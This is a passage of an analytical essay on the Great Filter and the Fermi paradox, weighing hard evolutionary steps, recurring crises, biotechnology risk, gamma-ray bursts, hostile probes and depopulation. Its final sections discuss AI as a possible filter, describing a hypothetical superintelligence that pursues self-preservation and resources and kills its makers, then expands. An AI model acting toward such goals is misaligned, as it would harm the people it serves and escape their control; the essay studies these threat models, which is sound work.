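Their argument removes one reason to think that the steps were hard, but it doesn't show that they were easy. If the first lineage through a step usually eliminates its rivals, we should expect to see one surviving lineage whether the step was hard or easy. By the law of likelihood, finding only one then favors neither view.

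The timing argument doesn't depend on uniqueness, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested it against an oxygen delay. In one version of their model, an earlier transition could not happen until oxygen levels were high, about 800 million years ago, and intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates lived on land, 340 million years ago. Fast transition rates became more probable, but over 60% of the probability remained on rates that give intelligence less than one chance in 10¹² of evolving. This result answers the claim that an oxygen delay makes intelligence likely, although much of the probability on slow rates still comes from the prior.

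Watson accepts many of the delays but keeps the hard steps. Oxygen took roughly half a billion years to build up after photosynthesis began to produce it, and more than a billion years passed between the first eukaryotes and the spread of animals. With such delays in the model, he finds that only two or three hard steps fit. Each would have to be much harder to make up for the missing ones. For three steps to replace Hanson's nine, each would need an expected time of nearly 3 × 10¹⁵ years. The fossil record can't rule that out, because the steps' actual durations would look the same either way.

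Telescopes may help settle the dispute. Watson expects them to find planets with atmospheres like the early Earth's, but probably none with an oxygen-rich atmosphere like ours. Oxygen should be much more common if Mills and colleagues are right that its rise was only a matter of time.

Hard steps may also be less evenly spaced than the simple model predicts. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall model disasters that can undo a step life has already completed. A planet that stays at a fragile stage for long will probably lose its progress, so the planets that succeed tend to be those that left that stage quickly. A hard step could therefore leave only a short gap in Earth's record.

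In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) suggest that two of the hardest steps, the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language, have something in common. A cell needs molecular machinery to read its genes, but the genes contain the instructions for building that machinery, so neither is much use without the other. The researchers argue that language posed a similar problem, and that evolution could reach a stable combination of code and interpreter only along a narrow path. If they are right, two obstacles separated by billions of years would be hard for the same reason, and each planet would face that difficulty independently. This is still a conjecture, and although it explains why the two steps might be difficult, it doesn't estimate how often life gets through them.

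### Ten crises, or seventy-eight

The obstacles after our stage are dangers to an existing civilization. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson argues that a natural disaster is unlikely to kill all life on Earth in the next million years, since nothing has done so for billions of years. He finds it far easier to imagine events that destroy civilization or kill all humans.

Suppose that every civilization faces ten independent crises and has an even chance of surviving each. They could be different crises on different planets. About one civilization in 1,000 gets through:

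$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{10}=\frac{1}{1024}$$

If a thousand civilizations reach our stage, we should expect about one to survive, and there is a 38% chance that none will. No single crisis destroys more than half of the civilizations that face it, but together the crises can easily leave no survivors.

The next table shows how many crises it takes for a 95% chance that nobody survives.

| Civilizations at our stage (*K*) | If one in ten survives each crisis | If half survive | If nine in ten survive |
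|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 11 | 72 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 15 | 94 |
| 1 million | 8 | 25 | 160 |
| 100 billion | 13 | 41 | 269 |
| 10²² | 24 | 78 | 509 |

The number of crises grows slowly compared with *K*, but the bottom row still requires a great many. Even reducing the expected number of survivors among 10²² civilizations to one takes 73 crises, each with a 50% chance of survival. Even if a civilization typically needs a thousand years to start expanding, rather than the few centuries that Hanson thought possible, 78 crises would mean one every thirteen years, each with a 50% chance of destroying it. It is hard to name ten independent dangers of that size. A civilization that stays at home for a million years has time for more crises, but then we also need to explain why it stays.

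Hanson allowed that only one in a million worlds at our stage might avoid nuclear war or ecological disaster, though he thought this unlikely. Those are about the odds of surviving twenty crises with a 50% chance each, and he pointed out that most of the filter would still need another explanation. His eleven steps require much less filtering after our stage. The first ten leave about a hundred civilizations in the observable universe, and a final one-in-a-hundred chance reduces the expected number of expansions to one. Mixed causes can therefore easily account for the failures after our stage if the early steps were hard, but would require an implausible number of separate disasters if those steps were easy and *K* is enormous.

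The calculation also assumes that a civilization that survives one crisis is no more likely to survive the next, which is probably wrong. Wars, famines and epidemics within one society may share a cause such as scarcity, and a society that manages scarcity well may avoid all of them. Suppose that half of civilizations are prudent and have a 90% chance of surviving each crisis, while the other half are reckless and have a 10% chance. Half of all civilizations still survive the first crisis. After ten crises, about 17% remain, nearly all of them prudent, compared with 0.1% if every civilization had even odds each time. After 73 crises, about one in 4,400 remains.

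A series of crises is therefore much less effective as a filter when the crises share an underlying cause. Sharing a cause also makes it harder to distinguish mixed causes from a recurring cause. If scarcity lies behind most of the disasters on most planets, someone could reasonably say that scarcity stopped those civilizations, even if the final disaster differed from planet to planet.

### Are ordinary survival statistics enough?

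In *Fermi and Lotka*, the philosopher Kent Peacock (2018) thinks that we don't need a special filter. He proposes that the universe is always dangerous and that few species survive a long succession of threats. He doubts that any single danger could be lethal enough at the same stage on nearly every planet. On his account, the number of threats matters more than their type, and the filter is partly behind us and partly ahead.

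He bases this on a pattern that Alfred Lotka found in 1926 among scientists, most of whom publish little while a few publish a great deal. The share of authors with *n* papers is roughly

$$f(n)=\frac{C}{n^a}$$

with *a* close to 2 and *C* about 0.6. Similar curves describe the number of tournaments that golfers win and the number of enemy aircraft that fighter pilots shoot down. Peacock notes that all of these involve repeated trials with only two outcomes, and suggests that the survival of species follows a similar law.

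But Lotka's law is a weak filter. With Lotka's own constants, 0.6% of species would survive ten threats, six times as many as with even odds at each threat. After 73 threats, about one in 8,900 would remain, compared with one in 10²² at even odds. Lotka's law would need some 77 billion threats to reduce survival that far. The law gives the share of authors with exactly *n* papers; the share with at least *n*, which is closer to what survival means, falls even more slowly. A larger exponent would filter more strongly, but Peacock doesn't estimate one for civilizations.

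A power law can arise because species differ in their chances of survival. If each species has its own fixed chance of surviving a threat, and every chance from 0 to 1 is equally common, the share that survives *n* threats is 1/(*n* + 1). This is the same calculation that gave a chance of 1/1,001 for a thousand failures under the uniform prior.

Under a curve like Lotka's, the fragile species die early and the survivors are hard to kill. Peacock is right that many ordinary dangers could add up to a large filter, but they do so most effectively when even the survivors remain vulnerable. He also applies the law to self-replicating probes, but there the argument is weaker still, because a few robust probes could copy themselves and replace all those that were lost.

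### One large obstacle or many small ones?

Spahn and Teufl looked for patterns among the settings of their model that make a lack of contact unsurprising. These settings tend to combine slow evolution with short space ages, but they form a continuum without pronounced clusters. No particular obstacle is needed, at least to explain missing signals.

Our prospects depend a good deal on how the filter is divided. In *Hope For A Lumpy Filter*, Hanson estimates the filter at 60 to 80 factors of two and imagines fifteen possible obstacles, ten behind us and five ahead. If 60 factors of two are spread evenly, each obstacle gets four, and we have about one chance in a million of passing the five ahead. If one obstacle chosen at random contains the whole filter, there is a two-thirds chance that we have already passed it.

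Hanson therefore hopes for a lumpy filter. His eleven steps from 1998 lie between these extremes. All eleven are equally severe, but ten are behind us, so we would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting through the last.

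## Does a shared cause have to stop nearly every civilization?

If most of the filter is one obstacle ahead of us, it has to stop nearly every civilization that reaches it, and the fraction required depends on *K*. The chance that nobody gets through is at least even only if the expected number of survivors is about 0.7 or less. With ten civilizations at our stage, a cause that stops 93% of them would be enough. With a million, a cause that stops 99% leaves 10,000 survivors, any one of which could fill the Galaxy. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* raises this problem for hypotheses of universal self-destruction, arguing that a 99% death rate would do little to explain what we see. According to the lecturer's summary of Brin's paper, even if only one species in a hundred survived some early crisis, the survivors would live long enough to dominate the Galaxy.

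*K* has to include civilizations in other galaxies. Suppose every galaxy has produced one civilization at our stage. By Kipping's figures, if ships travel at a tenth of light speed, a cause that stopped all but one in a million of these civilizations would leave us only an even chance of finding our own Galaxy untouched. If ships travel close to light speed, a cause that stopped all but one in a billion would leave the same chance.

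A cause that stops 99% of civilizations and one that stops 99.9999% both stop "nearly all" of them, but the second leaves 10,000 times fewer survivors. Evidence that a weapon is very dangerous may support the first figure but give almost no support to the second.

### Bostrom's two conditions

Bostrom thinks that the likeliest late filter is a technological discovery, and he gives two conditions for it. Virtually all sufficiently advanced civilizations must eventually make the discovery, and it must almost always lead to an existential disaster, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of potential. If a share *d* of civilizations make the discovery and it ends a share *k* of those, the share that escapes is

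$$1-dk$$

For only one civilization in a million to escape, the share that make the discovery (*d*) and the share of those that it destroys (*k*) must both be at least 99.9999%. If one civilization in a thousand never makes the discovery, at least a thousand in every million escape, however deadly the discovery is.

The disaster also has to happen before the civilization spreads out of its reach, not just eventually. Hanson notes that a devastating war would probably have to happen before a civilization spread across its solar system, unless the weapons could destroy its sun. An ecological collapse would have to come before machine intelligence freed the civilization from its biology.

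Asteroids and supervolcanoes fail Bostrom's test because they strike at random, so some civilizations will escape them. Suppose a civilization needs a thousand years to spread beyond the reach of any one disaster. For random impacts to leave only one civilization in a million alive by then, a fatal impact would have to occur about every 72 years on average.

Natural hazards may be worse elsewhere. In *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), the astronomer Milan Ćirković mentions that the debris disk around the nearby star Tau Ceti may contain about twelve times as much mass in colliding bodies as our Kuiper belt. But bombardment on that scale would mostly prevent intelligence from evolving, so the planets that do produce civilizations will tend to be those with fewer impacts.

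Collapses that a society can recover from don't explain the absence of advanced civilizations either. Bostrom points out that a collapse like Rome's or the Maya's would delay expansion by a few hundred or a few thousand years, while some planets are billions of years older than Earth. A thousand collapses that each set a civilization back 10,000 years would delay it by only ten million years in total.

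In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson extends this argument to extinction. If a disaster killed every human but left complex life alive, Earth would have about 1.5 billion years to evolve something like us again, so he counts the disaster as a delay. This reasoning works for a one-off accident but much less well for a recurring cause, because each new species would face the same danger. If a new one arose every 100 million years, Earth would get fifteen more attempts. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of getting past the danger, the chance that at least one would succeed would be only about fifteen in a million.

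Hanson also considers a future in which nobody dies, but a world government forbids expansion for as long as life survives because it fears that colonists would grow more powerful than itself. He worries about this roughly as much as about wars and other disasters that a world government could prevent. But a ban has to keep working, and if bans had a 99% chance of surviving each thousand years, only about one in 23,000 would last a million years.

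### Would every society change in the same way?

Several scientists have explained the silence by predicting how advanced societies mature. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that a civilization either destroys itself with nuclear weapons or stops being territorial and aggressive, so the survivors are the least likely to build galactic empires. Papagiannis expected that only societies that gave up continuous material growth would survive, leaving a Galaxy of "stable highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". Stephenson thought that a truly advanced intelligence would value quality and see no point in redundant quantity.

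Hanson quotes all three and objects that these changes would have to follow very reliably from situations like ours, which none of them gives a reason to expect. He calls the theories closer to wishful thinking than to serious social science. He adds that nobody has found a link between aggression and a tendency to colonize, once we account for temporarily powerful groups being both more warlike and more expansive. A society that is peaceful at home could therefore still colonize space.

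Sagan and Newman's account is the best of the three because it covers both aggressive societies, which die, and peaceful ones, which stay home. It fails if even a few civilizations are careful enough to survive and restless enough to leave. They recognized how much their account required, writing that the change must apply "with very high precision" to every individual.

Even if a crisis did leave only homebodies, Hanson expects selection to bring back the urge to expand wherever variation survives.

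Hart objected that any reason for staying home would have to hold for every species, and his objection applies to all such explanations. In the first paper of the Ĝ infrared search (2014), Jason Wright and colleagues gave the name "monocultural fallacy" to the mistake of assuming that every species would behave the same way. They also noted that anyone who replies that there were only ever a few spacefaring species more or less accepts Hart's conclusion that intelligent life is rare.

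Brin called the expectation that diversity will prevail "non-exclusiveness". Ćirković turns it into a rule that we should prefer hypotheses that rely on fewer independent local causes. He thinks nuclear self-destruction does badly by this standard because politics on distant planets is unlikely to be correlated, so each planet would need its own war with the same outcome.

If nuclear weapons killed nearly every civilization that built them, separate wars would all end the same way, so the number of wars isn't really the problem. Ćirković's preference is reasonable because we have little reason to think the weapons would be that consistently fatal to societies that differ in so many ways.

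### Traps that don't depend on culture

Physics and competition could make very different societies fail in the same way. In a strange example from physics, Hanson suggests that it might be easy to create new universes full of matter and energy, and that doing so might also set off a supernova-scale explosion that kept ordinary colonists from leaving the area. Societies would not need to share values to fail this way. He adds that how much this explained would depend on how consistently the explosions stopped the colonists.

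Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) suggest in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* that no civilization can sustain exponential growth. Those that try either collapse or switch to slower growth, and those that grow slowly haven't had time to reach us.

Limits to growth apply to every civilization, but filling the Galaxy takes very little growth. A civilization with a billion years could complete the necessary 36 doublings at a rate of one every 28 million years, or about 0.0000025% growth a year. Haqq-Misra and Baum's explanation therefore works only if almost every surviving civilization stops growing nearly completely, which is much harder to derive from physics than a limit on rapid growth.

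Competition can also make societies alike. Hanson expects the colonists of different regions to differ greatly in language, culture and body, but much less in choices that would put them at a reproductive disadvantage. He uses this to argue that most would expand. The same pressure could lead societies with very different values to build the same dangerous technology, if it gives its owners an advantage over their rivals.

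This reply supports Bostrom's first condition well, but his second less well. Atoms behave the same way everywhere and rivalry is probably common, so many civilizations may well discover the same weapon. Whether they survive it depends on their institutions, how many of their members can use it and how quickly they spread out, and physics doesn't determine any of these.

### A million people with the means

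The physician John Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, offers the most explicit model of a technology that meets both conditions. It has two quantities. *E* is the number of people or groups able to end their civilization, and *P* is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. They act independently, and the first attack or accident ends the civilization. The chance that it is still there after *y* years is

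$$(1-P)^{Ey}\approx e^{-EPy}$$

In Sotos's example, *E* is a million and *P* is one in a billion. The yearly risk is then one in a thousand, so half of all civilizations are gone after about 700 years and all but one in 10²⁴ after about 56,000. Sotos chose that fraction to match his estimate of 10²⁴ stars in the visible universe, so even if every star had produced a civilization, the expected number of survivors would be about one. Starting from a million civilizations, reaching that point would take about 14,000 years.

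His figure of one million comes from a hypothetical future in which hospitals worldwide employ people to write genetic treatments for individual patients and package them in viruses. To get a rough idea of how many people already have related skills, he counted about 1.56 million author names on papers about genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. About 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more papers.

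Sotos also explains why biotechnology should be universal. Life that evolves must pass on information, copying is never perfect, and the errors cause disease. Any intelligent species that wants to survive will try to correct these errors, and learning to cure genetic diseases also teaches it how to cause them. He expects a species to reach this point before interstellar travel, while its population is still crowded together on one planet. This is a better argument for Bostrom's first condition than most candidate filters have.

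The second condition is more plausible because risk accumulates over time. A one-in-a-thousand chance of destruction each year is fairly low, but if it stays the same for long enough, nearly every civilization would be destroyed.

| Years at a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year | Civilizations still alive |
|---|---|
| 300 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 56,000 | About 1 in 10²⁴ |

If a civilization can launch self-replicating probes within a few centuries, as Hanson thought possible, most civilizations in the model will do so before anything destroys them. Sotos treats each settled planet as a separate civilization with its own risk and says that rapid colonization would require him to rework the model. If settlements last a thousand years on average, their number will grow as long as each founds more than one successor in that time.

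The result also depends on the risk staying constant, which Sotos admits is unlikely in a real civilization. If better defences halved the risk every thousand years, about 24% of civilizations would never die of it. He replies that there may be no general defence. If biology allows a million different attacks and each takes a year to counter, a civilization could be exposed for a million years. Its defenders would also have to detect each attack, then make and distribute a remedy before the infection took hold. Some civilizations could easily be this vulnerable, but a filter requires nearly all of them to be.

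Sotos's assumption that every civilization faces the same risk matters even more. Suppose that one civilization in a thousand is much safer than the rest, with a yearly risk of one in a million. About 95% of these safer civilizations are still alive after 56,000 years, so the overall survival rate is about one in 1,060, which is 21 powers of ten higher than if all civilizations faced the same risk. Sotos writes that allowing *P* to vary around its average would make survival less likely. He is right about variation among the people within one civilization, since a single person determined to end it is enough, but variation between civilizations makes survival more likely overall because the safest ones survive.

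The model covers a civilization only until it goes silent, which Sotos says could happen through social chaos without extinction. By Bostrom's reasoning, the survivors of such a collapse would have plenty of time to rebuild.

### Gamma-ray bursts

A shared event doesn't need a million societies to make the same mistake. It does have to reach all of them.

The best-known natural candidate is a gamma-ray burst, a flash of radiation lasting seconds that can release as much energy as a supernova. In *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence* (1999), James Annis supposed that each burst kills most land life in its galaxy. The atmosphere blocks gamma rays, but a burst might destroy much of the ozone layer. Halving the ozone would let through about fifty times as much of the ultraviolet light most damaging to proteins.

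Annis estimated that gamma-ray bursts used to strike each galaxy every few million years and now do so about every 220 million. He also estimated that land animals need roughly 200 million years to evolve intelligence. For most of the Galaxy's history, a burst would have set evolution back before intelligence could appear. Intelligence would only now be emerging, in many places at about the same time, and would fill the Galaxy within another 100 million years.

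Annis doubted that a gamma-ray burst would kill an advanced civilization, so bursts would act as an early filter. They would keep civilizations from appearing, which leaves very few failed ones to explain. Ćirković prefers this explanation to hostile probes because we understand how it could work, and because it suggests that any neighbours we have are about as young as we are. He accepts that older life might survive in some places by chance.

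Astronomers disagree about how dangerous the bursts are:

- Piran and Jimenez (2014), in *On the role of GRBs on life extinction in the Universe*, put the chance of a lethal burst at 95% within about 13,000 light-years of the Galaxy's centre, and below 50% beyond about 33,000 light-years. They conclude that life can exist in only about 10% of galaxies.
- *Astrobiological Effects of Gamma-Ray Bursts in the Milky Way Galaxy* (2016) concludes that bursts may be uncommon here and no great danger to life. In its models, the crowded inner Galaxy has the greatest density of planets that survive.
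- *Is Gamma-ray Burst 221009A Really a Once-in-10,000 Year Event?* (2024) considers a population of bursts with narrow, powerful jets. If that model is right, every part of the Galaxy suffers a mass extinction about every 500 million years. Earlier work had assumed that bursts were dangerous only within about 3,300 light-years.

None of these estimates comes close to ruling out life throughout the visible universe. If bursts rule out life in 90% of galaxies, ten billion of Bostrom's 100 billion could still have it. If bursts strike every 500 million years on average, 37% of intervals that long pass without one. An extinction also need not force life to start over. Piran and Jimenez think there is an even chance that a burst caused one of Earth's mass extinctions in the past 500 million years, yet humans still evolved.

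Annis's version has the same trouble beyond our Galaxy. A burst affects the planets throughout one galaxy, but different galaxies have different bursts, and some go a long time without any. At his rates, about one galaxy in 1,100 would have had no bursts during the 200 million years ending five billion years ago. Settlers who left such a galaxy then, spreading at a tenth of light speed, would have covered about 500 million light-years by now. Over 100,000 galaxies lie within that distance, so if intelligence evolves as readily as Annis supposes, settlers from about a hundred of them should have reached us.

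### Hostile probes

Probes that hunt civilizations avoid some of these problems because they can copy themselves and keep watch. In *Xenology*, Brin compares them to the Berserkers of Fred Saberhagen's science fiction and imagines a civilization releasing them by accident. Ćirković adds that a peaceful probe might copy itself with an error that its descendants inherit. According to Ćirković, Brin considered deadly probes one of only two explanations consistent with both the observations and the diversity objection.

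One species is enough to build the probes, but they have to stop every other civilization before it sends out probes of its own, and keep doing so for billions of years. Ćirković notes that malfunctions could cause them to miss some regions. Any civilization that expanded from such a region would be hard to stop, since it too would be spreading exponentially.

To explain the silence beyond our galaxy, the probes would also have to reach other galaxies before civilizations there expanded. Probes from a single origin fill a sphere that grows no faster than light. Civilizations outside that sphere can expand freely, and we should see the results if they are close enough. A single origin can therefore explain the silence only if the probes began early and travelled fast, or if other civilizations are rare anyway.

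Our own survival is some evidence against probes that attack radio sources. Humans have been broadcasting for nearly a century, so our early signals would have reached any probe within about 45 light-years, and a fast response could have arrived by now. More than a thousand stars lie within that distance. The probes might still be farther apart or slower to act, but either would give a young civilization more time to escape.

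Ćirković also describes a scenario in which an earlier wave of colonists stripped our region of resources and left it a wasteland. This is another shared cause with a wide reach, but as he says, it doesn't explain where the colonists went or why we see none of their works.

### Running out of children

In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Darren Dougan (2026) proposes a much less dramatic recurring cause, which is that civilizations stop having enough children. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and a stable population needs about 2.1. Dougan expects the average to settle near 1.35. He projects that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, fall to ten million by 2549 and reach 10,000 around the year 3000. If the average settled at 0.6 instead, the population would fall to 10,000 by 2434.

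He thinks the same thing could happen to any species that has no predators and so evolves to have fewer offspring, keeps most of them alive with medicine, learns to prevent births, and becomes comfortable enough for other things to compete with parenthood. He calls the last condition the most controversial. The first three seem fairly likely for a technological species, but they only make a low birth rate possible.

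The population decline Dougan expects would have to include every group within a civilization. His own tables show 4.4 births per woman in sub-Saharan Africa and 3.1 in the Arab world. He expects both to keep falling, and he may be right about the averages, but a small exception could be enough. Suppose ten million people, a thousandth of humanity, and their descendants keep having three children per woman. With generations of thirty years, they would number ten billion in about 580 years, around the time Dougan expects the world's population to have fallen to ten million. The group would shrink if more than about 30% of each generation adopted everyone else's habits, so the exception isn't guaranteed. But depopulation fails as a filter if one such group persists in even a few civilizations.

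The decline may also end on its own. A society too small to maintain its industry might lose modern medicine and contraception, and start having more children again. Dougan considers such a cycle possible but finds no evidence for it, and expects machines to keep life comfortable. If they do, someone could launch a self-replicating probe at any time over those centuries. He replies that machines will not become conscious and will stop operating once nobody needs them, but a probe may not need consciousness to mine an asteroid and copy itself.

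### Precautions that everyone could take

Hanson hoped that if a late filter does stop nearly every civilization, knowing this would help us. He suggested taking extra care with physics experiments and ecosystems, and giving priority to sealed habitats like Biosphere 2, where some people might survive a disaster.

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman argued that such precautions have probably failed already. He compared our position to a story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper used in work on decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death, who knew he would go there, finds him the next day. If nearly every civilization at our stage fails, whatever precautions they usually take must usually fail too. Our decision to take one of them is therefore evidence that it won't work.

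The strength of this evidence depends on how common the precaution is. Let *f* be the share of civilizations that adopt it and *w* the share of those that go on to expand visibly. Their successes are part of the overall success rate *q*, so

$$w\leq\frac{q}{f}$$

If one civilization in a million succeeds and a tenth of them build refuges, a refuge leads to success at most once in 100,000 cases. If only one civilization in a million builds refuges, the formula sets no limit. Shulman concluded that we would need to think a precaution was good and also be very confident that we were highly unusual in adopting it. Cheap and obvious measures are the least promising, because others have probably tried them. Knowing about the Great Filter doesn't make us unusual, since any civilization with telescopes and some arithmetic could work it out. He allowed that a precaution might still improve our chances,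 even if we remained almost certain to fail.

The formula counts only civilizations that expand visibly. If a precaution saved every civilization that adopted it but also kept them from expanding, *w* would be zero and the precaution would still be well worth taking.

Shulman's argument also assumes a large late filter. If we are the first civilization to get this far, nobody has tried our precautions, and the silence is no evidence against them. Suppose a precaution has a 60% chance of working if there is no such filter and almost none if there is. Someone who gives the filter a 10% probability should lower the estimate only from 60% to 54%.

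## Could machine intelligence itself be the shared cause?

Bostrom included a superintelligent machine with destructive goals in his 2008 list of possible late filters, alongside nuclear war, engineered diseases and dangerous physics experiments. It is an awkward candidate because civilizations are also expected to rely on machine intelligence to travel between the stars. To act as a filter, the machine would have to stop nearly every civilization that builds it and then not spread visibly through space.

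### Why AI might stop everyone

In *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, Bailey (2023) arrives at AI largely by elimination. He thinks an early filter is unlikely because it would make Earth exceptional, and we should assume that Earth is typical. He argues that a filter ahead of us would have to strike before an intelligent species could adapt, which counts against climate change. Nuclear weapons are fast enough, but they take rare expertise to build, and humanity has lived with them for decades. That leaves technologies that spread easily and that their builders poorly understand, and AI is his leading example.

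In the first step, he ignores the observation selection effect, so that step gives us no reason to think that planets like ours are common. His reasons for choosing AI from among the late candidates are better.

Bailey compares an advanced AI to a second intelligent species on the same planet, and cites the fate of the Neanderthals after they met modern humans. He uses two ideas from Bostrom to counter the hope that AI would be friendly. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not care about its makers. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, improving themselves and acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any final goal. If that is right, AI could be dangerous on every planet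 even if the cultures that built it had nothing in common. Explanations based on how societies mature have no comparable mechanism.

*Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) adds a timetable. Garrett, a radio astronomer, assumes that other civilizations arise in our Galaxy and that all of them develop AI, and later superintelligence, early in their technological history. He expects this to happen before they can live on several planets, because software can improve almost without physical limits, while spaceflight has to contend with energy, materials and a hostile environment. He thinks superintelligence could arrive on Earth within a few decades, but a self-sustaining presence on other planets may take many decades or even centuries. That would leave a period in which a civilization has dangerous AI but still lives on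 only one planet.

He describes two ways a civilization could die during that period. Before superintelligence arrives, rival groups put AI in charge of weapons, and decisions made at machine speed escalate a conflict into something like a global nuclear war, which destroys both the civilization and its AI. After it arrives, a superintelligence that no longer needs its makers may regard their demands for energy and space as a nuisance and kill its makers, for example with an engineered virus. Settlements on several planets would help because some could survive a disaster elsewhere and learn from it.

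Garrett concludes that civilizations typically stay detectable for only 100 to 200 years. He puts this into the Drake equation with optimistic values for the other factors. The astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1 a year, and the three fractions for life, intelligence and technology multiply to another 0.1:

$$C\approx 0.1\times 0.1\times L=0.01\,L$$

If *L* is 100 to 200 years, the Galaxy contains only one or two detectable civilizations at any time, which is consistent with radio searches having found none.

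The fit provides little support for a short lifetime, because other values fit just as well. If the three fractions multiply to one in a million, civilizations could last ten million years and we should still expect only one. Garrett notes that biologists suggest values many powers of ten below the optimistic ones.

His numbers also make the absence of settlers harder to explain. A rate of 0.01 a year means a new civilization every century. If that rate had held for the past five billion years, 50 million civilizations would have come and gone in our Galaxy. Even if each had only about a one in 70 million chance of leaving behind machines that spread across the Galaxy, the chance that at least one did so would be about 50%.

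The timetable is based on a single example, humanity, whose outcome is still unknown. A species on a planet with gravity like that of Mars could reach orbit with much less fuel than we need, and might settle neighbouring planets before it built a thinking machine. A second planet also may not offer much protection, since a superintelligence that could kill everyone on one planet could presumably follow the survivors to another.

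### A machine that kills its makers should spread

Garrett acknowledges that a machine civilization would be well suited to space and could spread throughout the Galaxy. He takes the absence of any interstellar civilization as further support for a filter. But if superintelligent machines usually outlive their makers, that absence is evidence against his explanation.

Hanson made the point in 2010 in a parenthetical remark, writing that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible." In the same year, the researcher Katja Grace (2010), in *SIA says AI is no big threat*, developed a related argument. Gregory Lewis (2012), in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, took up Hanson's remark in a forum post, and republished his argument as *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015). With its assumptions spelled out, the objection runs as follows:

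1. Suppose that many civilizations reach our stage and that AI destroys nearly all of them.
2. An AI that can destroy a technological species, against its resistance, must be very capable.
3. Most goals are easier to achieve with more matter and energy, and nearly all of both lie beyond the home planet.
4. Such an AI would therefore expand into space.
5. By now we should see some of these expansions, or one of them should have reached us.
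6. We see none, so the supposition in step 1 is probably false.

For the Great Filter, it doesn't matter whether a civilization or its AI does the expanding. In *Superintelligence 27* (2015), a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, Kenzi Amodei points out that a rogue AI would be as visible colonizing the universe as its makers would be. A site that produces such an AI has passed the whole filter, even if the AI's makers are all dead. So *q* must be at least the share of civilizations that produce an expanding AI. If a million civilizations had reached our stage and none had expanded, the rule of three would put that share below three in a million.

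Bailey's version is especially vulnerable to this objection because it explains the danger of AI by its drive to acquire resources. He seems to recognize what this premise implies, since near the end he suggests that the filter might be one species' AI, now moving through space and wiping out any biological rivals that reveal themselves. AI would then be a shared event rather than a recurring cause, and it would face the same problems as other explanations based on hostile probes.

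The people most worried about AI were not generally the ones proposing it as the filter. According to a reply to Lewis, rationalists around the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI, already believed a hostile AI would make the absence of advanced civilizations harder to explain.

### Does the silence make AI safe?

The objection rules out having both many civilizations at our stage and AI that usually expands, but either can still be true without the other. Lewis describes a universe where a planet has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing intelligent life, and intelligent life has only a one-in-ten chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. No other civilizations would be visible, but AI would still be by far the greatest danger to anyone who existed.

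How much the silence should reassure us about expanding AI therefore depends on how likely we thought it was that we were alone. Suppose there are either no other civilizations at our stage or a thousand. Suppose also that we think it equally likely that half of all civilizations produce an AI that expands visibly and that practically none do. If there are a thousand others and half produce expanding AI, the chance of silence is about 10⁻³⁰¹, so we can discard that combination, but we would expect silence under the other three.

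| Chance beforehand that we are alone | Chance that AI often expands, before the silence | The same chance after the silence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 47% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 16% | 50% | 14% |

The 16% in the last row is the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy according to Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's model, after allowing for life's early start on Earth. Someone who accepts this figure would have quite strong evidence that AI doesn't often lead to expansion.

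An AI that expands across the Galaxy may be doing exactly what its makers want, and it would be as visible as one that had killed its makers before expanding. Seeing neither therefore gives no reason to change an estimate that, say, three in four expanding AIs would turn on their makers. The silence lowers the chances of the best and worst outcomes of superintelligence in the same proportion, and raises the chance that something stops us before either happens.

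*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* misses this. It argues that unless we are unique, some unknown factor must halt a civilization's growth long before indifferent machines could consume everything in reach. It concludes that we should worry about the Great Filter rather than the usual AI scenarios. This argument depends mostly on the condition "unless we are unique". Even if we are not unique, the unknown factor could be an AI that kills its makers and then stops.

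Grace concluded, more cautiously, that a large filter counts against a very large expansion by AI. Such a filter is some evidence for larger obstacles both behind and ahead of us, and the expansion would require the obstacles ahead to be tiny. She thinks the effect is much stronger for anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption. Without that assumption, it may be very weak, because in the calculation by Sandberg and colleagues, hardly any of the shortfall in civilizations came from what happens after our stage.

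Amodei thought that the argument should change our priorities. Bostrom had judged faster progress in computer hardware undesirable, partly because he thought waiting was much less dangerous than AI. If the filter is ahead of us and isn't AI, waiting is more dangerous than he assumed. One participant in the reading group proposed racing to build self-replicating robots in space, arguing that such robots can't be what silences civilizations. Shulman's objection to precautions applies here too. If the filter is late, other civilizations have probably thought of the same plan, and nearly all of them must have failed or never tried.

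### An early filter or hard AI

In 2014 Stuart Armstrong turned the objection into a dilemma, arguing that either the filter is behind us or AI is hard to build. A civilization with AI could easily colonize the universe, so the filter must strike before AI. If AI is easy to build, we could have built it already or be about to, which leaves little time for a filter to stop us first.

If a million civilizations have reached our stage, AI has to be so hard to build that hardly any of them ever manage it, however long they try. A technology that takes a thousand years of research isn't hard enough, because a thousand years is very short compared with the age of the Galaxy.

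Progress in AI makes that difficult to believe. By December 2026, AI systems were proving famous mathematical conjectures. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, proved one that Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi had posed in 1966, by abandoning an approach that all earlier work had shared. The remaining steps may be hard, but only a very strange obstacle could keep a species that got this far within a century of its first electronic computers from ever finishing.

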